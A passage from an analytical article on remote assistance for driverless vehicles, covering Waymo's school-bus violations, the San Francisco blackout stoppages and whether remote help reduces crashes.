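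The preliminary facts show that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and that the vehicle then moved, but not why the assistant gave that answer. The NTSB has not described what was on the assistant's screen, how long the assistant took to answer or which replies the software offered. Waymo could retrain or replace a careless assistant, but if a poor picture or a confusing question misled a careful one, the next assistant could make the same mistake.

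Markey's office has criticized Waymo for using assistants overseas, but the assistant who made this error was in Michigan. A single case doesn't show whether assistants abroad make more or fewer mistakes. To show that, Waymo would have to publish each center's error rate on similar questions.

### Other Waymos passed school buses too

Waymos had been passing school buses for months before the Austin assistant answered "No", and at least some of those incidents had a different cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) opened a federal investigation into an incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The vehicle came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA's summary does not mention a remote assistant.

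Waymo recalled its software that December and attributed the problem to the software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote, the ADS is designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. An August 2025 software release changed how the ADS predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a Waymo waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on to clear the road because the ADS classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with this behavior. It updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

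| Date and place | What happened | Published explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025, Atlanta | Waymo stopped, then drove around the front of the bus | None in NHTSA's opening summary |
| 25 September to 14 November 2025 | 12 citations for passing stopped buses | Software concluded that the Waymo was impeding a priority vehicle |
| 12 January 2026, Austin | Waymo stopped, asked for help and passed the bus | Assistant wrongly answered "No"; probable cause not determined |
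| 14 January 2026, Austin | Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route | None so far |
| 25 March 2026, Austin | Waymo passed a bus while children were boarding | None so far |

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that the NTSB had added the last incident to its investigation.

The recall would not have prevented the error of 12 January. Its main change was to stop the ADS from prioritizing traffic flow over waiting for a bus with its signals on. In Austin, the vehicle waited until an assistant told it that the signals were off. The recall report mentions "other enhancements" around school buses without describing them, and it contains nothing about remote assistance.

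On 3 December 2025, almost six weeks before the assistant's wrong answer, NHTSA sent Waymo a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency asked what role remote assistance plays at stopped school buses, and what criteria the ADS or the assistant uses to decide whether the vehicle may proceed. It also requested video of any remote involvement in the incidents and an explanation of how Waymo changes the assistants' interface.

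On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of incidents after the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). According to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after November 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the January CBS News report, which counted at least two dozen violations in Austin but only four or more since the update. Either many more followed or NHTSA is counting a different set of incidents.

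The published accounts identify a remote assistant's error in only one of these incidents. Remote assistants may have made errors in others, but the recall report shows that the ADS could pass a bus without any human mistake.

### What the onboard check could not test

Shi and colleagues distinguish advice that helps a vehicle sense its surroundings from advice that helps it plan a movement, and the question in Austin was about sensing. Once the ADS accepted that the signals were off, the bus was just a large vehicle standing on the other side of the road. The ADS could then have planned a path past it, found the path clear and followed it exactly, and still have broken the law. (This is a reconstruction, since neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published how the software used the answer.)

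In Waymo's video of the cyclist, the remote assistant's advice conflicted with something the ADS had measured. In Austin, the measurement most likely to conflict with the assistant's advice was the ADS's reading of the lights and stop arms, but the vehicle had requested help with that reading.

The companies' assurances that the ADS refuses unsafe advice therefore cover less than they seem to. They may well hold for advice about which path to take, and the Austin case doesn't contradict that, because there is no sign that anything blocked the way past the bus. Waymo's 2024 explainer also says that the ADS does not rely solely on an assistant's input. But the Austin vehicle stopped, requested help and moved after it received the answer. It seems to have relied on that answer alone, though it may have had some other reason to proceed. Zoox's promise to reject guidance that conflicts with reality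 has the same limit, because the ADS can detect a conflict only with the parts of reality it has interpreted correctly.

In its recall report, Waymo says that the sensors and software for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while its vehicles drove past stopped buses, and that no collisions resulted. If a child had walked into the road in plain view, the Austin vehicle would probably have braked. But a bus can hide a child until the last moment. At 25 mph, a vehicle that starts braking half a second after a child appears, and slows at 8 meters per second squared, travels about 13 meters before it stops. A vehicle that waits for the stop arms to fold is already stopped, but the remote assistant's wrong answer removed that protection and left only emergency braking.

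### A red light in San Francisco

An earlier case may show the same weakness. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) reproduces Waymo's report of an incident in San Francisco in January 2024. A Waymo carrying a passenger was waiting at an intersection and began to move while its light was red. As it entered the intersection, it detected a moped on the cross street and braked. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the Waymo, which had already stopped. There was no contact, and the report lists no injuries. Waymo filed it because the passenger said the moped might be damaged.

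By March 2024, commentators were attributing the vehicle's starting on a red light to a remote assistant's mistake. Waymo's report confirms the red light, the braking and the fall, but doesn't mention remote assistance. It lists the ADS as engaged and the driver type as "None", which would be correct whether the ADS started on its own or on bad advice, because the ADS is always the driver in remote assistance.

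If an assistant did cause the start, this failure is more surprising than the one in Austin. Recognizing a red light is a routine task for an ADS, so it should have had good grounds to reject the instruction. The report doesn't explain why the vehicle moved. Perhaps it couldn't detect the light clearly, or its software allowed a human instruction to override what it detected. Its collision avoidance did stop it before it hit anyone, but the rider fell while trying to avoid the vehicle.

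### How a careful assistant can get it wrong

The most relevant experiment comes from the German Aerospace Center. Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, tested a prototype workstation with 34 people aged 23 to 31. All of them had the technical qualifications that German law requires of a "Technical Supervisor", its name for a remote assistant. They handled three kinds of simulated request:

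- A vehicle had stopped for a puddle because the reflections of nearby buildings confused its sensors.
- Something was blocking the vehicle's lane.
- The vehicle needed a new route.

Participants handled these requests under three levels of mental load. At the lowest level, they had no other task. At the second, they also compared each item in a sequence with the one before it, and at the third, with the one two places back. This memory task stood in for the other demands of the job, such as helping several vehicles at once. The extra load made participants slower to resolve a request after accepting it, but not slower to accept it. Schrank and colleagues concluded that people could still gain sufficient situation awareness and resolve the scenarios quickly.

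That is reassuring about workload, but we learn little from it about wrong answers. The hypotheses about performance concerned two response times and the score on the memory task, not whether the advice was correct. Participants also rated their own situation awareness, and someone who is confident but wrong about a bus's lights would presumably give a high rating. The participants were young engineers with a strong interest in automated vehicles, working on routine scenarios, and an assistant several hours into a night shift may perform quite differently.

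Schrank and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people who watched a place through remote video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. They adopt the engineer Mica Endsley's model of situation awareness, in which perception, understanding and prediction are successive levels, each depending on the one before. At the Austin bus stop, the assistant had to notice the lights and stop arms, understand that traffic must wait, and anticipate that children might cross. The question covered only the first of these, so an assistant could have answered it without thinking about children.

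The question's wording may also have contributed to the mistake. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so a "No" could mean either that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. "Signals" could refer to red lights, stop arms or even turn signals. A strobing light is dark between flashes, so it may appear off in a quick look or a single frame. The NTSB has not said whether any of this affected the answer.

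An assistant who joins mid-scene can also pick up misleading clues. The assistant in Novi had not been monitoring the Waymo and probably did not see the stop arms swing out, unless they rewound the video. But they may have seen a car drive past the bus shortly before they replied. People often infer what is allowed from what other drivers do, which is a poor guide in Austin. Waymo's chief safety officer told CBS News that human drivers there had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year before the school district reduced the number.

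Time pressure could make each of these errors more likely. German law forbids time-critical remote interventions, but Schrank and colleagues still treat the time to accept a request as a key measure because it affects whether a control center is economical. Waymo also scores its assistants on handling time. In the experiment, people under extra load took longer to finish. If an employer's targets or a line of waiting cars keeps assistants from taking longer, they may look less carefully, though the experiment did not test this. A car was waiting behind the Waymo in Austin, but there is no public record of how long the assistant took to answer.

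### Should one answer be enough?

The most direct remedy is to get a second assistant's answer. How much this helps depends on how the ADS assessed the situation before it requested help and on whether the two assistants tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose that assistants correctly identify active or inactive signals 99% of the time. (This is a made-up figure, because no company publishes a real one.) If *p* is the ADS's own estimate of the chance that the signals are on, the chance that they are on despite a "No" is:

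chance = (*p* × 0.01) ÷ (*p* × 0.01 + (1 − *p*) × 0.99)

The table gives the result for one "No" and for two from assistants whose errors are unrelated.

| ADS's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 80% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 95% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% |

If an ADS already estimates a 95% probability that a bus's signals are on, it should not move after one "No", even from a very reliable assistant. The Austin vehicle had stopped for the bus, so it presumably had some evidence that the signals were on, but its estimate is not public. A sensible rule would require more confirmation when the assistant's answer contradicts the ADS's own estimate.

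The last column is too optimistic because real assistants see the same pictures and answer the same question. If a blurred image misleads one person, it will probably mislead the next. Suppose the second assistant was bound to repeat half of the first assistant's errors for this kind of reason. In the 80% row, a second "No" would then reduce the risk from 4% to about 2%, instead of 0.04%. The second assistant would be less likely to repeat an error if they saw a different camera view or a later stretch of video and didn't know the first answer.

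A company could get second opinions without doubling the workload by acting on a single "Yes" and asking again only after a "No". If an assistant wrongly says "Yes" when the signals are off, the vehicle waits longer than necessary, but after a wrong "No" when they are on, it may drive into the path of a child.

A stricter rule would bar assistants from clearing a vehicle to pass a school bus. The ADS would wait until its own sensors showed that the stop arms had folded or the bus had left. This would have prevented the Austin error if the ADS could recognize those changes. But an ADS that mistook a parked delivery truck for an active school bus could block the road for a very long time.

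### Better questions, better views and fewer bus encounters

Companies could also reduce the number of wrong answers assistants give. They could split the Austin question into "Is this a school bus?" and "Is a stop arm extended?", and offer "I can't tell" as a reply that keeps the vehicle where it is. An enlarged view of the bus with several seconds of video would help an assistant distinguish a flashing light from a dark one. These changes are inexpensive, but Schrank and colleagues tested only one workstation, so its good usability ratings don't show that a better display prevents errors.

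With better evidence, the ADS would not need to ask the assistant. School Bus Fleet reports that Waymo has been working with the Austin school district on tests to understand the lighting patterns of stop arms. The magazine also describes HAAS Alert's Safety Cloud, a commercial product that school bus fleets can use to warn approaching drivers. If a driverless vehicle received such a warning directly from the bus, it would have evidence that did not depend on its cameras or on the assistant's interpretation of their images. However, the warnings are for human drivers, and a bus without the equipment would send none, so a vehicle could not treat the absence of a warning as permission to pass.

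Vehicles could also stay away from school buses. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have put safety drivers on board, or used online bus-tracking apps to avoid the places where buses were. The Austin school district had asked Waymo to stop operating while students were being picked up and dropped off, and Waymo refused. Keeping away would have protected children from software errors as well as remote assistants' wrong answers, but it would have reduced service in the busiest hours. Koopman wrote before the NTSB published the assistant's answer. He warned against guessing the cause before the agency had finished investigating, but his proposals don't depend on what the cause was.

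The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. This suggests some improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and citations depend on someone catching the violation. Koopman points out that the reports came mainly from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta they depended on observers. Even if the improvement is real, the number of citations doesn't show whether it came from better driving software or better answers by remote assistants. Waymo could show this by publishing how often its assistants are asked about school buses, how many of their answers are wrong and how many of those wrong answers the vehicle does not follow.

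## What if help comes late or stopping is itself dangerous?

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymos waiting for answers at dark traffic signals, and some of the stalled vehicles held up fire crews, buses and an ambulance. Much of the case for remote assistance assumes that a vehicle in doubt can usually stop safely and that a slow answer will only delay it. The Waymo at the Austin bus stop fits that assumption, since it endangered nobody until it moved.

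### Where a stopped vehicle is a hazard

Tandon and colleagues point out that a minimal risk condition lowers the risk of a crash only if the people nearby can adapt to a stationary vehicle. In a live lane, the drivers behind have to see it in time to stop. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs about 25 meters to stop from 25 mph, but about 85 meters from 60 mph. A stop that is a nuisance on a city street can therefore cause a crash on an expressway, especially just past a bend.

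A vehicle stopped at a junction can block several streams of traffic. One stopped near an emergency can endanger someone streets away who is waiting for an ambulance. A fire can double in size in one minute, according to *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a City and County of San Francisco presentation on an earlier series of robotaxi stoppages. If someone is under the vehicle, the danger is that it will move.

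In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has spent four years pushing for SAE to set a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition, which can be just a stop in the lane. He says that a vehicle that pauses in an active lane to await remote assistance, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at Level 3 instead of Level 4. A company that accepted this would have to show that its vehicles are safe while waiting for help as well as while driving.

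### The San Francisco power outage

A substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may cross, and wait for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks early in its deployment "out of an abundance of caution", according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), and they had worked in smaller outages. Its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday.

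The times below come from Waymo's January filing to the state regulator, city records in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages described in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 PM | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's vehicles cross them without notable trouble, by its account |
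| 2:20 PM | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling some vehicles because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo stops it on the way |
| 5:43 PM | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a vehicle blocking the way to a fire on Grant Avenue |
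| 5:46 PM | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the same street |
| 5:53 PM | The dispatcher is still on hold |
| 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 PM | The city receives more reports of stuck vehicles than at any other time |
| 8:24 PM | The co-chief executive texts that all the reported locations are clear |

Waymo says the trouble began at about 5 PM, but the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing in March that problems began "almost immediately". The records offer some support for her account. A surge that started at 5 PM cannot explain the vehicle at the substation, and dispatchers were calling Waymo's hotline from about 3 PM. The surge began around sunset, when unlit signals become harder to see, though Waymo has not said whether darkness contributed.

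Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the state's definition, the vehicle could not proceed without outside help. Some vehicles stopped more than once, as The Voice of San Francisco noted, so the reports of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis confused the number of stops with the number of vehicles. Waymo adds that the total includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and erratic driving by others, not just stops at dark signals.

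After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. In the other cases, at least 63 according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, people had to retrieve the vehicle.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. Vehicles already waiting at junctions still needed an answer from remote assistance, and vehicles returning to a depot had to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo also let passengers finish their trips, so some vehicles kept driving through the blackout after 5:55 PM.

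### How long did people wait?

Waymo has not published how long its vehicles waited for an answer that evening. In its filing, the company said only that response times were "longer than typical", and its representatives declined to tell the March hearing how long vehicles had obstructed traffic. At a conference in January, the company had also withheld the number of stops. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), a Waymo representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which vehicles obstructed first responders.

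The count of stops at least sets a minimum. At two minutes each, 1,593 stops add up to 53 hours of standing still, and the true total must be higher, though not all of that time went on waiting for an assistant. The city recorded how long some other people waited:

- The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Staff first called Waymo at 5:28 PM and were still asking when a field team would come at 5:55 PM.
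- A stalled Waymo delayed one city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.
- Dispatchers called Waymo's first responder hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers this a serious undercount because staff were too busy to record everything. It also acknowledges that the harm from stalled vehicles is hard to distinguish from the effects of the blackout, which alone would have slowed traffic and increased 911 calls. SFMTA does not say in its filing what happened to the patient waiting for the ambulance.

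### Why requests pile up

Suppose that 800 vehicles ask for help at the same moment, 20 assistants are free, and each answer takes 30 seconds. (This is an illustration, not an estimate for Waymo.) The longest wait is:

longest wait = vehicles × time per answer ÷ assistants

The assistants answer 40 requests a minute, so the last vehicle waits 20 minutes, and the average wait is about 10.

In a real blackout, vehicles request help at different times and may need it again at the next dark signal. Suppose each of the 800 drives for 12 minutes between requests. While all of them are moving, they send 67 requests a minute and get only 40 answers, so the queue grows. Waiting vehicles send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once enough are waiting to reduce new requests to 40 a minute. Each vehicle then drives for 12 minutes and waits for 8, repeatedly, until the power returns or the company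 intervenes.

The same 20 assistants would be more than enough on an ordinary day. If each vehicle requested help once an hour, at unrelated times, fewer than seven assistants would be busy on average. Twenty could handle almost any chance cluster of requests, because a parked truck in one street doesn't make a vehicle across town need help. In a blackout, the same problem affects neighboring vehicles together, so average demand is a poor guide to staffing. Answering all 800 within a minute would take 400 assistants, compared with the roughly 70 Waymo has on duty worldwide, and nearly all of the 400 would be idle on a normal day.

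Preventing requests is much cheaper than hiring enough assistants to answer them quickly. Doubling the staff in the illustration to 40 cuts the longest wait from 20 minutes to 10, which is still far too long for an ambulance. If a software change prevented nine in ten requests, the original 20 assistants could answer the remaining 80 in two minutes.

The order in which assistants answer requests matters too. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the outage, so freeing one vehicle might have required moving another first. He suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and reassigning requests, which could make delays grow faster than a shortage of assistants alone would. If requests were answered first come, first served, a vehicle in front of an ambulance could wait behind one on an empty street. Waymo told the March hearing that it had since created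 a kind of triage for operational problems.

An event that leaves many vehicles needing help at once also strains the backups. Waymo's representatives said that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the first responder hotline, so the callers who most needed priority seem to have had to wait too. Roadside crews presumably had to get through the same traffic jams. Smith points out that if the blackout had also taken down the wireless networks, no advice could have reached the vehicles.

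Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked at the hearing how the city could rely on assistants in the Philippines during an emergency. Waymo's Chinmay Jain replied that their location "had no implications" for the outage, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). This is plausible because working from overseas adds a fraction of a second of latency, and the delays that evening lasted minutes.

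Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the vehicles' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". That description fits the decision to keep carrying passengers for almost an hour after requests surged. But the blackout caused a backlog because the system's design required vehicles to wait for confirmation.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, and vehicles that meet a dark signal there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", Jain said (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company says it has also improved its staffing for major incidents and its training for hotline staff, but it gave the hearing no figures.

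Marking a region replaces hundreds of separate answers with one human decision, so it addresses the cause of the backlog. It also shouldn't reduce safety much at most junctions. The assistant's second opinion is useful on an ordinary day, when a signal that looks dark may be a working one hidden by glare, but it adds little during a blackout, when the signal almost certainly is dark.

Remote help may do more for safety where a police officer is directing traffic, as happened at some San Francisco junctions that evening. A vehicle that treats the junction as a four-way stop without asking for help has to notice the officer and understand the gestures by itself. Waymo has not said whether its vehicles still ask for help when an officer is directing traffic.

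The fix is also specific to power cuts. "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem," Koopman said in *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Roy, 2025). An earthquake could damage roads, start fires and fill evacuation routes, and no single instruction to the fleet would cover all of these. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, defended Waymo's performance and thinks the vehicles could have avoided the jams if the company had let them proceed without the extra check. He is probably right about dark signals, because the vehicles already had a workable rule for them. They have no such rule for the aftermath of an earthquake, so they might need human help then.

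### Other mass stoppages in 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads in Wuhan, in central China. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The doors would open, but The Express Tribune (2026) reported that some riders were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. TechNode reported that the emergency buttons failed, the customer hotlines were busy, and there were several rear-end collisions with stalled vehicles. Police said that nobody was injured.

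Those collisions are the most direct evidence from these events that a stop in a live lane can cause crashes. But Wuhan is less comparable to San Francisco as a case about remote help, because police attributed the stoppage to a suspected system failure rather than a surge of requests (Caixin Global, 2026). If the failure cut off the vehicles' connection or disabled their software, more remote assistants would not have helped.

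Waymo tells passengers in a stalled vehicle to stay seated with their belts on, but lets them decide whether to get out. On an elevated road neither choice is clearly safe, because another car may hit the stalled vehicle from behind, and a passenger who gets out is on foot among moving cars.

San Francisco had another mass stoppage on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos stalled in gridlock after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge and several ran out of battery (The Next Web, 2026, *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4*). More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours (KQED, 2026). A remote assistant can't recharge a battery or clear a traffic jam, so this was mostly a failure of planning. In a July letter, Mayor Lurie cited both the blackout and the fireworks and asked state regulators to make companies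 prove they can handle major events (Alvarez, 2026, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie calls for tougher robotaxi rules*).

### When responders have to move the vehicle

When a driverless vehicle is in their way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals. If that fails, they try to reach the company through the vehicle's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company's staff cannot move the vehicle remotely, they may let the firefighters drive it away. Every step takes someone away from the emergency. Waymo knew of two vehicles that first responders had moved by hand on 20 December, while the city documented at least four incidents of first responders moving automated vehicles.

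The mass shooting in Austin early on 1 March 2026, where a Waymo blocked an ambulance, shows how long the last step takes when the company does respond. Axios reconstructed the timings from a bystander's video and from Waymo:

- About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a code on the vehicle with his phone to contact Waymo's specialists.
- About 30 seconds later, he got access to the vehicle and climbed into the front seat.
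- He then needed nearly a minute, in communication with Waymo, to disengage the ADS and drive into a nearby parking garage.

Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance looked for another route, and police said the blockage had no serious consequences.

This was close to the best case for the procedure, since only one vehicle was in trouble, Waymo had no reported backlog, and the officer followed the steps in Waymo's training guide. He still spent about a minute and a half dealing with a robotaxi at the scene of a mass shooting. Waymo's tool for inching a stalled vehicle forward would not have helped, because it is only for high-speed roads. A remote driver might have cleared the road sooner, but would have had to steer by camera through a crowd in the dark.

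It would be better to keep the vehicles away from emergencies. San Francisco sends robotaxi companies "avoid the area" messages. It sent two about the Grant Avenue fire, at 5:32 and 5:37 PM, but a Waymo still blocked a fire unit there. The city's emergency and fire departments want the messages to go directly into Waymo's software so that dispatchers don't have to phone, but the company would not commit to this at the hearing. Even an automatic message would come too late for a vehicle already on the street when the emergency begins, as the one in Austin may have been. In those cases, responders still depend on the hotline answering quickly, and a 2024 California law requires an answer within 30 seconds from July 2026.

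### After a crash

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it gets the vehicle out of traffic, but it can also make a crash much worse. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

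Tandon and colleagues list the dragging as a failure of perception and control. The ADS evidently did not recognize that a person was under the vehicle, and it began the maneuver almost at once, before a remote assistant could have looked at the scene and stopped it. A faster network or a larger staff would not have given an assistant enough time. An assistant can prevent this kind of injury only if the vehicle stays stopped until a human has checked where everyone is.

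A vehicle that waits for help on an expressway may be hit from behind, and if it crashes during a blackout, its request could be in a queue with hundreds of others. A company could reduce these risks by making vehicles wait only when they may have struck a person, and by answering those requests first.

On 23 January 2026, an unoccupied Waymo was driving at 17 mph near an elementary school in Santa Monica when a nine-year-old girl ran into the road between two stopped cars, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The Waymo braked but hit her, and she fell, then walked to the curb. The vehicle stopped in its lane almost immediately and stayed there at first. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed it to the curb, where it remained until the police arrived. The girl reported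 minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

The assistant called for help and chose when to move, both useful things that an empty vehicle might not have done well. But the girl had walked away, so it was easy to see that she was not under the vehicle. If a person had been trapped beneath it, an assistant might not have seen them through the cameras.

Waymo's ADS is supposed to pull over after a collision without waiting for human input, but this vehicle stopped in its lane and moved to the curb after the remote assistant gave it directions. The NTSB has not said whether the software would have moved the vehicle without those directions, or how many minutes passed before it moved.

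## Does remote assistance reduce crashes overall?

Waymo's vehicles have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets, but the crash figures cover the driving software and the remote staff together. They don't show whether the staff prevent crashes, cause a few, or mostly get stuck vehicles moving again. Experts and companies disagree about the staff's effect, partly because they define safety differently.

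### Is assistance a safety measure?

An AutoVision News article on the AVSC's 2023 best practice described remote assistance as "improving operational availability and not safety", since it saves the cost and delay of driving out to a stuck vehicle. The wording was the outlet's, but Koopman expressed a similar view when it interviewed him. He said the best practice leaves the vehicle fully responsible for safe operation, and he saw the danger as a vehicle failing to request help when it should.

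Motional also plays down the safety role. It told Markey that it does not use assistance "as a failsafe", and in an engineering article it ties assistance to commercial success, because a passenger who sits through an unexplained stop may choose a human driver next time. But Motional gives some requests high priority because they have safety implications, so it doesn't treat assistance as entirely separate from safety.

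The best reply to the availability view comes from Koopman's own later writing. His *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* lists decisions that an assistant might make and that could hurt someone if wrong, including whether a shape is a person or an optical effect, when to enter the opposing lane, and whether to move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. He and the journalist Junko Yoshida now argue that assistants "very much have a role to play in safety", as Koopman writes in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*. This is compatible with his 2023 comments, because an assistant's wrong answer can still cause harm when a document makes the vehicle responsible for safety.

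Koopman (2025) still worries that vehicles will not detect when they need help. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* attributes many robotaxi incidents to this failure, including incidents at two companies involving freshly poured concrete.

Several companies describe remote help as an extra layer of protection. Waymo says this of its vehicles' requests for second opinions. Tesla says in its letter that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety", but also that the ADS can drive safely without them.

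Remote assistance adds redundancy only when the ADS and the assistant can each judge the scene alone. This is the case when the assistant checks a sound answer from the ADS, but not when the ADS asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene. Koopman's *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI* illustrates the second case with an imaginary vehicle that asks a remote person whether a light is green. Its training has made it almost certain to move once the person presses "go", so the software issues the command to move without adding a second check. Waymo's claim of redundancy is therefore plausible when the assistant gives a second opinion, but weak for questions like the one in Austin, where the vehicle passed a school bus after the assistant answered incorrectly.

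Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told WIRED that driverless-vehicle companies keep quiet about their remote assistants because openness would reveal "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey likewise views vehicles that stop when they lose their connection as evidence of dependence on remote assistants.

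*Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) answers the first part of Cummings's argument well. A vehicle that never asked for help would have to stop in unclear situations or proceed with unwarranted confidence. Taxi drivers radio their dispatchers when they are unsure, and nobody concludes that they can't drive. Koopman agrees that needing help does not make the technology a failure. But this doesn't answer Cummings's complaint about secrecy, and Miller himself criticizes the industry for preferring not to draw attention to its remote assistants.

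A vehicle can be safe even if it pulls over when it loses its connection. It needs the connection to finish the trip, but needs it for safety only if pulling over is dangerous or if the vehicle cannot pull over alone. Koopman (2026) applies this test in slides on robotaxi operations, requiring the vehicle to stay safe even in a communications blackout.

### Why advice comes too late for most sudden collisions

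Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 meters ahead of a vehicle traveling at 25 mph. The vehicle reaches that point in 1.8 seconds. If a remote assistant takes five seconds to answer, the vehicle will have traveled 56 meters by then at that speed.

A faster remote assistant wouldn't help much, because the vehicle has to recognize a problem before it can request help. If the ADS detects a pedestrian, it can brake without help, and if it doesn't, it has no basis for a request. Advice could matter when the ADS detects something but cannot identify it, though a cautious vehicle would already be slowing down.

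Waymo says it doesn't use remote assistance requests to avoid collisions. Koopman thinks a remote person who joins a chaotic scene might need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it, and may only be able to help reliably once the vehicle is in a stable state.

*Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* distinguishes a supervisor, who watches continuously and intervenes even without a request from the vehicle, from a "decider", who acts only from time to time. The assistants at companies such as Waymo are deciders. A supervisor might notice that a vehicle was heading for wet concrete, whereas a decider would see the concrete only if the vehicle sent a request about it.

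### Slower ways to help or harm

Assistance can still affect crashes that take longer to develop. The same step in the process can often work in either direction.

| Step | How it could help | How it could harm |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a scene | Corrects a wrong guess by the ADS | Replaces a correct guess with a wrong one |
| Waiting for an answer | Keeps an unsure vehicle from moving | Leaves it where another car may hit it |
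| Ending a stop | Clears a live lane or an ambulance's path | Moves the vehicle while someone is at risk |
| Responding to a crash | Gets emergency help and checks for trapped people | Approves a movement without seeing an injured person |
| Reusing answers as training data | Teaches the ADS to handle the next similar scene | Teaches it an assistant's mistake |

Where a vehicle stops may matter as much as how long it waits. Tandon and colleagues describe severe weather in Austin in 2024, when several automated vehicles pulled over in places that partly blocked traffic, including a ramp area. The stopped vehicles also made it harder for human drivers to see ahead. A remote assistant with a view of the ramp might have suggested a better place to stop if the request had come early enough and the weather hadn't obscured the cameras.

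Assistance can also change what companies do. A developer with remote assistants can make its ADS more cautious, because it no longer has to send out a field worker whenever a vehicle stops. But Koopman suspects that companies also use assistance to justify removing safety drivers too early. He also warns that pressure to reduce the number of requests works against safety. A record of assistants' individual answers would not show these effects.

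### An example with 10,000 school bus questions

Whether a remote assistant's answer makes the road safer depends on what the vehicle would have done without it. In a hypothetical example, vehicles send 10,000 questions about school buses, some of which are loading children while others have their signals off.

Suppose the vehicle, deciding for itself, would wrongly pass the bus in 2% of these cases, or 200 times. If it asked an assistant instead, and the ADS caught none of the assistant's mistakes, it would wrongly pass in 1% of cases, or 100 times, which is half as many.

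Now suppose the vehicle would otherwise have waited until its own sensors showed that it could go. It would never have passed wrongly, so asking for remote assistance adds 100 wrong passes. But the vehicle also spends less time stopped behind buses that aren't loading anyone.

| What the vehicle would do without an answer | Wrong passes without asking | Wrong passes after asking |
|---|---|---|
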